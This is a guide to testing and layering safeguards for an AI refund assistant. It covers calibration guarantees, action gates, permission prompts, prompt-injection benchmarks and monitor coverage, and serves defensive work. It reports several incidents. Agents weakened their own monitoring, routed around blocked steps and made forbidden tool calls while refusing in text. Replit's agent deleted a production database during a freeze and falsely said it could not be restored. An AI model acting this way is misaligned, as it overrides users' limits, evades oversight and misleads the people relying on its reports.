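The reason is harder to establish. Two models may share a blind spot, or some actions may be hard for any model to judge, and Yang's data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also didn't include anyone adapting attacks to the checks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which reviews older research on redundant systems, notes that a real opponent can look for whatever the checks have in common.

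Based on the figures, pairing a language model with fixed rules looks better for the retailer than buying a second language model. But the rules have to suit the actions they check. Yang's rules missed 53% of violations on a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for, and at that rate it helps little if their errors are independent of another check's.

A company that measures its own pair should first decide what counts as a miss. One of Yang's models often answered "review" instead of "block". It missed 1.4% of violations if a referral to a person counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. The first figure makes sense only if somebody reviews the referrals.

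### Guarantees from calibration data

A test result describes past cases, while a deployer wants a promise about future ones. A family of methods called conformal risk control gives one without assuming anything about how the scores behave. The retailer collects *n* known violations, has the check score them, and picks the highest threshold at which

(number missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the miss rate it will accept. The extra 1 treats the next violation as a miss in advance. With 99 violations and α at 5%, the check may miss four of them. With 19 it may miss none. With 18, even a perfect score gives 1/19, or 5.3%, so the only threshold that keeps the promise is one that blocks everything.

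That happened in an experiment where Ray calibrated 23 judges on halves of a set containing 35 violations, so each half held 17 or 18. With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge blocked everything. At 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of the acceptable instructions. The guarantee was valid at both targets but useless at 5%, so a supplier that advertises a guaranteed miss rate should have to publish the false-block rate beside it.

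A guarantee is also empty if a check that does nothing can meet it. For example, if one exchange in 10,000 is a violation, a check that misses every violation still meets a guarantee that missed violations will make up less than 5% of all traffic.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses a related weakness, where a good average hides poor results for one kind of field. Its method sets a separate threshold and limit for each kind of field in a tool call, so a long record of harmless order numbers can't offset errors about who receives the money.

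Longer tasks need more data. If an assistant may make ten tool calls in a conversation and the retailer wants at most a 5% chance that a bad call gets through, Ray's method limits the chance to 0.5% per call. By the formula above, that requires at least 199 known violations, with none missed.

#### When the guard gives no score

Many commercial models answer "block" or "allow" and give no score, so there is no threshold to move. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) vary the guard's system prompt instead. Their simpler procedure generates 20 prompts, tests each on known attacks, and calculates an upper limit on each prompt's true miss rate. It discards the prompts whose limit exceeds the target, then picks the remaining prompt that blocks harmless text least often.

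If a prompt misses none of *m* attacks, the upper limit is

1 − β^(1/*m*)

where β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With β at 10%, a single prompt needs 22 attacks without a miss to certify a miss rate of 10%. Anyone who tries 20 prompts gives luck 20 chances, so each prompt has to meet a β of 0.5%, which takes 51 attacks.

The simpler procedure found no prompt it could certify in four of twelve settings and returned nothing, which is better than returning a prompt that blocks everything. A second procedure, which rewrites prompts based on their failures, found one it could certify in all twelve. With GPT-5.4-mini as the guard on one collection of prompt injections, the guard wrongly blocked 11% of harmless texts at a miss target of 30%, 15% at a target of 20%, and 22% at a target of 10%. Every certified prompt stayed within its miss target on fresh test data.

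#### What the guarantees assume

All these methods assume that future violations and the calibration set are drawn at random from the same population. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the attacks, the users or the guard model can void the certificate, and that it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying new wordings. Ray calculates that if an attacker can add η to the miss rate at each of *H* steps by altering what the judge reads, the guaranteed limit rises from δ to δ + *H*η. The short false claim of an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by at least 20 percentage points for most of the judges Ray tested, far more than a 5% guarantee allows.

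The guarantee is still useful for ordinary mistakes that stay the same from month to month, such as an assistant misquoting the returns policy, but it is a poor basis for promises about fraud.

### Proofs about the classifier itself

Some researchers try to prove properties of a classifier without sampling future traffic. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) passed 10,000 toxic texts through each of three classifiers they had trained, and recorded the numbers that the last layer computed for each text. They treated each text's numbers as a point, drew a box around each classifier's points, and asked whether the classifier would flag every point inside the box.

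The last step of such a classifier multiplies each number by a weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*. If the box runs from *l* to *u* in each direction, the lowest total anywhere inside it is

Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

One calculation therefore checks infinitely many points. Suppose each text is described by two numbers with weights 2 and −1, *b* is 0, and the classifier flags totals above 0. Toxic texts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both get a total of 2, so it flags both. But the box around them also contains (1, 4), where the total is −2. The classifier doesn't flag that point, so the proof fails.

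It failed for every box and every classifier in the study, even at a very cautious threshold. These classifiers therefore lack a guarantee, but the study didn't find an attack on them. A corner of a box may not correspond to any text a person could write, and the researchers can't turn a point back into words.

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the toxic texts, which give a probability instead of a yes or no. At each classifier's best-balanced threshold, coverage was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for BERT. The BERT classifier reached 100% only at the very cautious threshold, so a stronger guarantee again meant flagging more text. The study covers toxic language in classifiers the researchers built themselves, and a retailer can't yet ask a supplier for this kind of proof about voucher promises.

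### Run the check without blocking first

The safest way to set a first threshold is a shadow run on real traffic, like the month-long run Anthropic used for its classifiers. The retailer then labels the replies the check flagged. If the check flags 20 acceptable replies out of 40,000 in a month, the false-block rate is about 0.05%, though given chance variation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.08%.

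A shadow run can't show how a system will behave once blocking begins, because a block changes what the system does next. Ray describes two systems that produce identical records as long as nobody blocks anything, so no analysis of those records could tell them apart. After a block, one stops safely and the other tries a new violation.

Ray also ran an agent on the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. One gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when the gate was on. A stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, and five others succeeded only when it was on. In a larger set of runs, the stricter gate blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's success at its real tasks fell from 25% to 18%.

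After the shadow run, the retailer should turn on blocking for a small share of conversations, perhaps 5%, and compare them with the rest. It should look at completed refunds and repeat attempts as well as the check's verdicts.

### Look for the errors nobody reports

Once blocking is live, the retailer has to search the traffic it allowed for misses, because they usually don't produce complaints the way false blocks do.

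Random sampling rarely finds the violations that the check missed. In the earlier example, 15 violations a day are among about a million allowed exchanges, so a sample of 1,000 has only a 1.5% chance of including even one. Staff will find more by reading exchanges that scored just below the threshold. They should still read some at random, because some violations score far below it.

A slower and stronger model can read far more than people can. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after it replies. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with a classifier that makes its own mistakes, but the method has uncovered large-scale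 misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. A small shop could have a strong model reread every reply the live check allowed that day, and have staff review only the ones it flags.

Appeals reveal the opposite error, when the guardrail blocks a legitimate request. In its post about Fable 5, reproduced on a page titled *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic tells users to report a mistaken flag with a feedback command, a thumbs-down or, for programmers, an appeal form. It also admits that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust will mean more false positives for a while. Appeals undercount false blocks because many customers will switch to a competitor instead, and some appeals will come from cheats trying to find the threshold. A staff member should therefore decide each appeal without explaining the score.

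Every confirmed error belongs in the retailer's test set. But if the retailer keeps adjusting the threshold until the check does well on the same 200 cases, the result will overstate how well the check works on new cases. The retailer needs a second set that it doesn't use until the final test.

### Retest after every change

A new policy can make old labels wrong, as the December vouchers would. A new main model writes differently, so a check that worked well on its predecessor may become less accurate. If the deployer rents the guard from a supplier, the supplier can also change it.

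Yang asked for one version of Claude Opus as a judge and received another in 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those, the only trace was a field recording which model had answered each call. Results for the Claude Sonnet judge show how much such a difference can matter:

| Judge | Violations missed | Acceptable actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, first collection | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, later collection with the version fixed | 3.8% | 20.1% |
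| Sonnet 5 | 17.0% | 1.1% |

The cases were the same each time. Nobody recorded the guard's exact version during the first collection, and changes to the instructions around the cases may explain part of the gap between the first two rows. A shop that had set up its process around the first row would still have been unprepared for the second, when the guard flagged about one acceptable action in five. The retailer should keep the guard on a fixed version where the supplier allows it, log the version that actually answers, and rerun its test set before accepting a new version.

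### Decide what happens when a check fails

Checks also crash and time out. The software then either lets traffic pass (failing open) or stops it (failing closed). If nobody chooses between the two, the software uses the programmer's default.

The refund gate should fail closed, sending requests to a staff queue whenever it is unavailable. An attacker may be able to cause the failure, for example with a message so long that the check times out, and then ask for the refund. The usual rate of improper requests, one in 2,000, may therefore understate the risk during an outage. If the gate is unavailable 0.1% of the time, about 40 of the month's 40,000 refund requests would go to the queue. A check on tone can fail open, provided the software logs the gap and someone rechecks those replies later.

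There is often a middle course. For example, if the classifier that checks answers against the refund policy is down, the assistant can keep answering questions about orders and send the shop's standard paragraph to anyone who asks about refunds.

A check can also stop working because something switched it off. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. The retailer's assistant should run under an account that can't change a threshold, edit a log or restart a check, and a person should get an alert whenever any of these settings changes.

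## Check an agent's actions before they take effect

A check on an agent's actions needs the facts behind each call. The retailer's refund tool, for example, takes only an order number and an amount, so a call to refund €180 on order 5521 looks the same whether the pan arrived broken or the customer has already been refunded.

### Why text checks don't carry over

Ray measured the difference with Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's guard model. On a hand-built set of 60 agent actions, the model caught 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the acceptable actions. Ray also used material from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. On this material, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' tasks.

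The 54% figure is rough because the second test had only 35 attack goals, and Ray presented each as a line of instruction without a conversation or a live tool call. One would still expect a drop, because Llama Guard looks for harmful content, and a request to send money to an account is harmful only if the account's owner didn't make it.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse in its reply while making the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested this by giving six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asking for data the rules put off limits, usually with a jailbreak. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call but refused in its final reply in 21% of runs, and the other five models did so in 2% to 8%. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals came with a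 forbidden call. In some runs it wrote "[REDACTED]" in its reply while passing real values, such as social security numbers, to a tool.

Adding a paragraph about safety to the system prompt raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call from 31% to 73%. The model still attempted at least one in the other 27%.

Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after the tool calls, so a model may sometimes have fetched the data, noticed the problem and stopped. That would excuse some lookups, but not a refund. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful calls open-weight models made came with a refusal in the same message.

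According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), the models seem to keep much of their information about what is harmful but refuse at a different threshold. Much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone asks the model to use it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) adjusted models' internal signals to encourage refusal, which reduced both unsafe calls and legitimate tool use. A retailer choosing a model should therefore count the refund calls the model attempts under pressure, because its refusals in conversation are a poor guide to how it uses tools.

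### Narrow permissions

The retailer can start by restricting the refund tool. The tool's account should be able to return money only to the card that paid for the order. Like the order lookup, it should have access only to the logged-in customer's orders. Someone who plants an instruction in a delivery note then can't send himself a payment, even if the model follows the instruction.

A system can also narrow an agent's permissions during a conversation. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, describe Progent, a system that applies rules to tool names and arguments and can tighten those rules as the agent works. The retailer could use the same idea to let the assistant refund only the order it has just looked up.

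These limits have to exist in software, because a model may assume that they do. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a jailbreak and decided not to help bypass security. It then chose to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The researchers' gate blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

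### Typed actions with limits

A typed action is a request with fixed fields, each of which accepts only certain values. The retailer's refund action might have an order number, an item and a reason, where the reason must be "arrived damaged" or "returned within 30 days". It doesn't need an amount, because the software can calculate that from the price paid and any earlier refunds, so the model can't get it wrong. A field that accepts any database command would remove these limits.

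In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested such a design in a working business application. The application publishes a list of actions the current user may take, validates each request and carries it out itself. In 25 trials, the assistant completed 23 tasks and did nothing unsafe. With some of the safety layers off, it completed 17. Precise error messages helped the model correct bad requests, while the less protected version retried after generic errors or falsely reported success.

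Sohail and Haider tested a system they built themselves, and 25 trials is a small number. Even if the trials were a random sample of real use, finding no unsafe actions in 25 trials would be consistent with a true rate of unsafe actions as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

Their most useful result concerns two errors that the application's own checks missed. The model changed the wrong record, but the user had permission to change it and every field was valid. An assistant could make the same mistake with a refund if a customer bought one €240 mixer for herself in March and an identical one for her sister in September. Before proposing the refund, the assistant should ask which mixer she means, and the software should show her the item and order date from the shop's records so she can confirm the choice.

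### Keep instructions apart from data

One defence against planted instructions, such as a request for extra refunds in a delivery note, is to decide what the agent may do before it reads them. CaMeL, another system that Toyoda and colleagues describe, derives the agent's permissions from the user's request and controls the sequence of actions and where data may go.

For the mixer, the retailer's software could turn the customer's message into a short plan to look up this order and then propose at most one refund on it, before the model reads the record. The delivery note might still mislead the model about whether the refund is due, but it couldn't add a second refund to the plan.

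CaMeL treats the user as trusted, but a shop can't do the same with a customer who is asking for money. Her message shows what she wants, but it doesn't prove that she is the manager, or even that the bowl is cracked. The retailer therefore has to decide which source may fill each field in the call. Her login identifies the customer, the shop's records supply the price and delivery date, and her account of the damage remains a claim until a person or system checks it.

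Many deployers leave instructions and data mixed and scan for attacks instead. In Meta's open-source *LlamaFirewall* (2025), one scanner looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, another checks the agent's reasoning for signs that it has abandoned the user's goal, and a third looks for insecure code. On AgentDojo, the combined system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026). The share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 42.7%.

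That is a large reduction in attacks with a moderate downside. But AgentDojo tests attacks written in advance, and someone targeting the retailer could keep rewriting a delivery note until it got past the scanner. A plan that allows one refund still limits the agent to one, whatever the note contains.

### A classifier that approves actions

Checking some calls still requires judgement. Suppose the customer writes that the bowl cracked when she dropped it last week, and the assistant enters "arrived damaged" as the reason. Every field is valid and the order is hers, but a classifier that compares the proposed call with the conversation could catch the error.

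The best-documented check of this kind is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review, while most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier. The classifier has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a second stage that reasons about whatever the first flags.

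The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results so that planted instructions can't reach the classifier. LlamaFirewall's second scanner instead relies on the agent's reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

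Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

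*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, focused on that weakness, using 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope or level of risk. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, and wrongly blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. The 81% doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work, because the requests were deliberately ambiguous and another Claude model did the first round of labelling, with human verification. By the published counts, 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

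The retailer can choose its classifier's inputs as auto mode does, but the classifier has to check something different. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised the action, and every customer who requests a refund has authorised it. The retailer's classifier should check whether the customer's messages and photograph support the reason on the form. The retailer should leave the assistant's own account of the case out of the inputs because it could mislead the classifier.

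### A person's approval for steps that can't be undone

The mixer costs more than €200, so the gate holds the refund for a member of staff to review. This is the slowest check, and it may not be the safest, because people approve routine requests almost automatically. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

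Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

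The testers had less to lose than people working on their own code, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The decline over a session also matters for the retailer. If 5% of its 40,000 monthly refund requests exceed €200, staff will receive 2,000 cases a month, or about 90 each working day, and one person reviewing them all would soon tire as the testers did.

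Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but people probably also read them more carefully. The retailer can encourage its reviewers to take similar care by dividing the cases among several people and showing the photograph, the price and the customer's earlier refunds on one screen. It can also mix in a few invented bad refunds to measure how many the reviewers stop.

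Approval should apply only to the exact call the reviewer saw. If the model later changes the order or the item, the software should require a new approval. Despite its own results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The retailer's fixed rules should run before the review, so that an inattentive reviewer can't release a refund that breaks the daily cap.

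### Find the actions that no check inspects

A check can inspect only the actions that pass through it, and an agent may have other ways to act. The 51 misses that never reached auto mode's classifier are an example. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths from a model's decision to a real effect, then worked out which of them a check at each of seven positions would cover.

A gateway in front of web-based tools reliably covers one path. A check inside the harness, the software that runs the agent and its tools, covers five. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13, but it would show only that a program had opened a file, for example, and not that the purpose was a refund. Even combined, checks outside the kernel miss five other paths, including jobs that the agent schedules for later and background programs that keep running after the tool call ends.

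The researchers also replayed 15 fixed actions on real software and compared each check's log with a separate record from the operating system. Together, a gateway and the harness's own permission system inspected all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, inspected seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it monitors only some kinds of system event.

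The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the coverage figures come from analysis. The study also didn't measure whether inspected actions got the right verdict. Its method is still useful, because the retailer can apply a simple version by comparing the gate's log with the bank's record of refunds. Any refund that appears only in the bank's record bypassed the gate.

An assistant with two tools and no way to run code has few such paths. But the telephone team's software may issue refunds too, and the shop may add a second agent next year. A gate in the assistant's own software checks only that assistant's refunds, so the retailer should put the rules on amounts, dates and daily totals inside the refund service, which every refund has to go through.

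### A blocked agent tries something else

An agent that can't complete a step often looks for another way. In one incident Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. An agent can respond the same way when a gate refuses an action. Logs from an unguarded agent, including those from a shadow run, can't show this because no gate blocked its actions.

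Ray illustrates this with an invented two-step model, and its probabilities are easy to apply to 1,000 refund conversations:

| First proposal | Conversations | Improper refunds |
|---|---|---|
| High risk score | 400 | 320 |
| Low risk score | 600 | 120 |

Without a gate, the shop pays all 440 improper refunds. Judging from these logs, a gate that blocks high-scoring proposals should reduce that to 120. But in Ray's model, the blocked agent makes a second proposal, which gets a low score and is improper 60% of the time. The gate lets it through, so the 400 blocked conversations produce another 240 improper refunds. The total is 120 + 240 = 360, three times the predicted 120.

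Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls produced no detectable fall in the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. This is weaker evidence about deterrence than it seems, because a run counted as unsafe from its first forbidden attempt, and the model learned about the gate only when a call was blocked. A run in which the model gave up after one refusal would still have counted as unsafe.

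A gate can do better if it keeps a record of its decisions. In Ray's model, a gate that also blocks the second proposal after a high-scoring first one brings improper refunds back down to 120. It also blocks 160 proper second proposals, in addition to the 80 proper refunds it blocked the first time, and somebody has to deal with those customers.

Auto mode is more lenient, because a coding session may involve hundreds of actions. The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to a person. A refund conversation rarely needs a second attempt, so the retailer can switch off the refund tool after one block and pass the case to staff. If the only problem was a missing order number, the assistant can ask for it and try again.

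### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without his permission. By his account, the agent erased the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him the data could not be restored, but the restore worked when he tried it.

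A narrow permission would have prevented the deletion, because an agent with access only to a development copy can't erase live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development and production databases automatically.

Typed actions would also have worked if the list had let the agent add a record or propose a change but not erase a table. Separating instructions from data would probably not have helped, because nobody had planted an instruction. The agent was working for its own user and went beyond what he wanted.

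A classifier like auto mode's might well have blocked the command, since it was destructive and Lemkin's messages included the freeze. But Anthropic's miss rate on real cases of this type is too high for such a classifier to be the only protection for a live database.

If the software had required approval, Lemkin could have refused, and he probably would have read the prompt because he had just declared a freeze. He had already told the agent to get his approval, but the software didn't make it wait for his answer.

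## Measure how much each layer contributes

Suppose the retailer loses almost nothing to refund fraud in its first three months. The model may be declining the bad requests, the gate may be stopping them, or nobody may have tried a clever fraud yet. The gate's log can't show which explanation is right, because a request that the model declines never reaches the gate. The retailer needs to know which it is before it moves to a cheaper model or loosens a check that annoys customers.

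### Run the same attacks twice

The retailer can set up a copy of its assistant that can't move real money, plant instructions in 200 delivery notes, and run all 200 twice, first with the runtime checks off and then with them on. Let *a* be the attack success rate against the model alone and *s* the rate with the checks on. Then

*s* / *a*

is roughly the share of the model's failures that the checks also miss. Only attacks that beat the model matter here. A classifier that flags 95% of the planted notes adds nothing if the model obeys only the other 5%.

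Anthropic published such a test in November 2025 for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model read web pages and act in the browser. An automated attacker combined known injection techniques and got 100 attempts in each test environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the safeguards from the extension's first release and 1.4% with new safeguards.

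The model resisted 92.0% of attacks by itself and 92.4% with the old safeguards. A company that tested only the finished product would have seen just the second figure and might have credited the safeguards. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance could account for the 0.4-point difference. The new safeguards missed about 18% of the attacks that beat the model. Results were similar for three other Claude models, where the old safeguards missed more than three-quarters of such attacks and the new ones missed at most a fifth.

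This ratio gets harder to measure as the model improves. If 12 of the retailer's 200 notes fool the model and 3 of those also get past the checks, the estimate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 57%. The retailer can get more data on the gate by replacing the model with a short script that proposes hundreds of improper refunds. It should also run honest requests both ways, because a gate that stops every refund would look perfect in a test with only attacks.

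### Anthropic's newer browser test

By May 2026 Anthropic's models had nearly beaten its previous browser test, so the company asked professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, to find new attacks. The new test has 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. This table combines the results from Anthropic's May system card for Opus 4.8 with those it published for Opus 5 in July. In all of these results, the model reasons before it acts.

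| Model | Attempts that succeed, model alone | Environments broken, model alone | Attempts that succeed, May safeguards | Attempts that succeed, auto mode (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% | – | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 7.0% | – | 0% |
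| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 8.5% | – | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.8 alone are identical in both cards, so Anthropic evidently used the same environments and attacks, and the rows can be compared. Auto mode here combines a classifier on the agent's actions with probes that check tool outputs for planted instructions.

Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 alone and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 alone. Adding auto mode to Opus 4.8 lowered the rate more than switching to Opus 5 did, to one success in 1,290 attempts.

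Mythos Preview resisted attacks far better than Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but worse when both had the May safeguards. A company buying a model with safeguards should therefore have ranked the two differently from a company buying the model alone. The safeguards also helped Sonnet 4.6 much less than Opus 4.8. Anthropic trains its probes on a model's internal signals, which may be one reason a result for one model doesn't carry over to another.

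The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that Opus 5's result of zero breaches depends on auto mode. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true breach rate of 2.3%. It is even weaker evidence about auto mode, because attacks beat Opus 5 alone in only 11 environments. No failures in 11 is consistent with auto mode missing as many as 24% of such cases. Opus 4.8 gives better evidence, since attacks succeeded in 81 environments without auto mode and in one with it.

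The red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned in May that those attacks might not expose weaknesses specific to other models. Attackers who adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than attacks from a fixed test set.

### A gap in Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic reports that it performed similarly or better on every injection test, except that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak spot as text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5 that they need to handle.

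If one of the retailer's employees pastes a supplier's email into the assistant and asks for a summary, any instruction hidden in the email arrives as part of the employee's message. A probe that inspects tool results never receives it, and a classifier like auto mode's uses the user's messages to decide what the user wants. The same instruction could therefore get past the training and both checks. The retailer's software can reduce the risk by giving staff a separate upload field and labelling its contents as a document.

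Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, followed in October. Pogorelec (2026) reports that it also improved, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

### Why the results don't form a trend

Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% against an automated attacker in November 2025. Six months later, Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% on a newer version of the browser test, in which professionals attacked it in more complex environments. Because the tests differed, the higher rate doesn't show a fourfold decline in safety. Opus 4.8 had a rate near zero on the previous version.

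Anthropic's coding test changed in a similar way. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, could no longer beat the latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker. Anthropic warns readers not to compare the new results with those in earlier cards. If a developer replaces each test once its models beat it, the published rates will jump with every replacement, even if each model is better than the last.

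Different tests can also rank the same models differently. On a Gray Swan test of planted instructions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. In the browser environments, Mythos 5 on its own was about 30 times as easy to attack as Sonnet 5.

A single model's resistance can also vary widely between kinds of work. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical desktop. The retailer's assistant reads order records through a tool and never opens a browser, so a test of tool use would be more relevant than any figure in the table above.

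### One try, ten tries and a hundred

The per-attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, so it tends to rise as the attacker gets more tries. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in a Gray Swan test succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

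If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. If attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the rest, an attacker would succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would also fit, but any mixture of easy and hard scenarios gives lower figures than the formula if the attempts within each scenario are independent.

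The browser results are even more uneven. About 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 alone succeeded (3.7%), all of them in 11 of the 129 environments. More than 40% of the attempts in those 11 succeeded, so hardly any environment had a risk close to the average.

The per-attempt rate is a better guide to the harm from people who try once, and the per-scenario rate is a better guide to the harm from someone who keeps looking for a weak spot. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests get more attempts than real ones usually would, since repeated attempts make detection more likely. But repeated attempts make detection more likely only if someone is counting them. A customer can open a hundred new chats in an evening, so the retailer should count blocked refunds per account, across all conversations, and alert staff when the number climbs.

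### What other developers disclose

VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by late spring 2026. Anthropic gave rates for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, in most cases both with and without safeguards. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, which measured resistance to known attacks that arrive through connectors, the links between the model and outside services. The score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If it is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The tests differ too much to compare this result with Opus 5's browser rate, which is also 3.7%.

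Google said Gemini 3 has stronger resistance but gave no number. Meta published results for LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails, on a public benchmark, but they don't show how a particular model would perform in a product.

The nearest thing to a common scale is the Gray Swan test on which Mythos 5 beat Sonnet 5. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. Competitors attacked models in 28 scenarios, and the test reuses 1,130 of their attacks that transferred well from one model to another. Anthropic published these results with Opus 5:

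| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, succeeded 3.1% of the time. The success rate against Opus 5 was lower even with 15 attempts.

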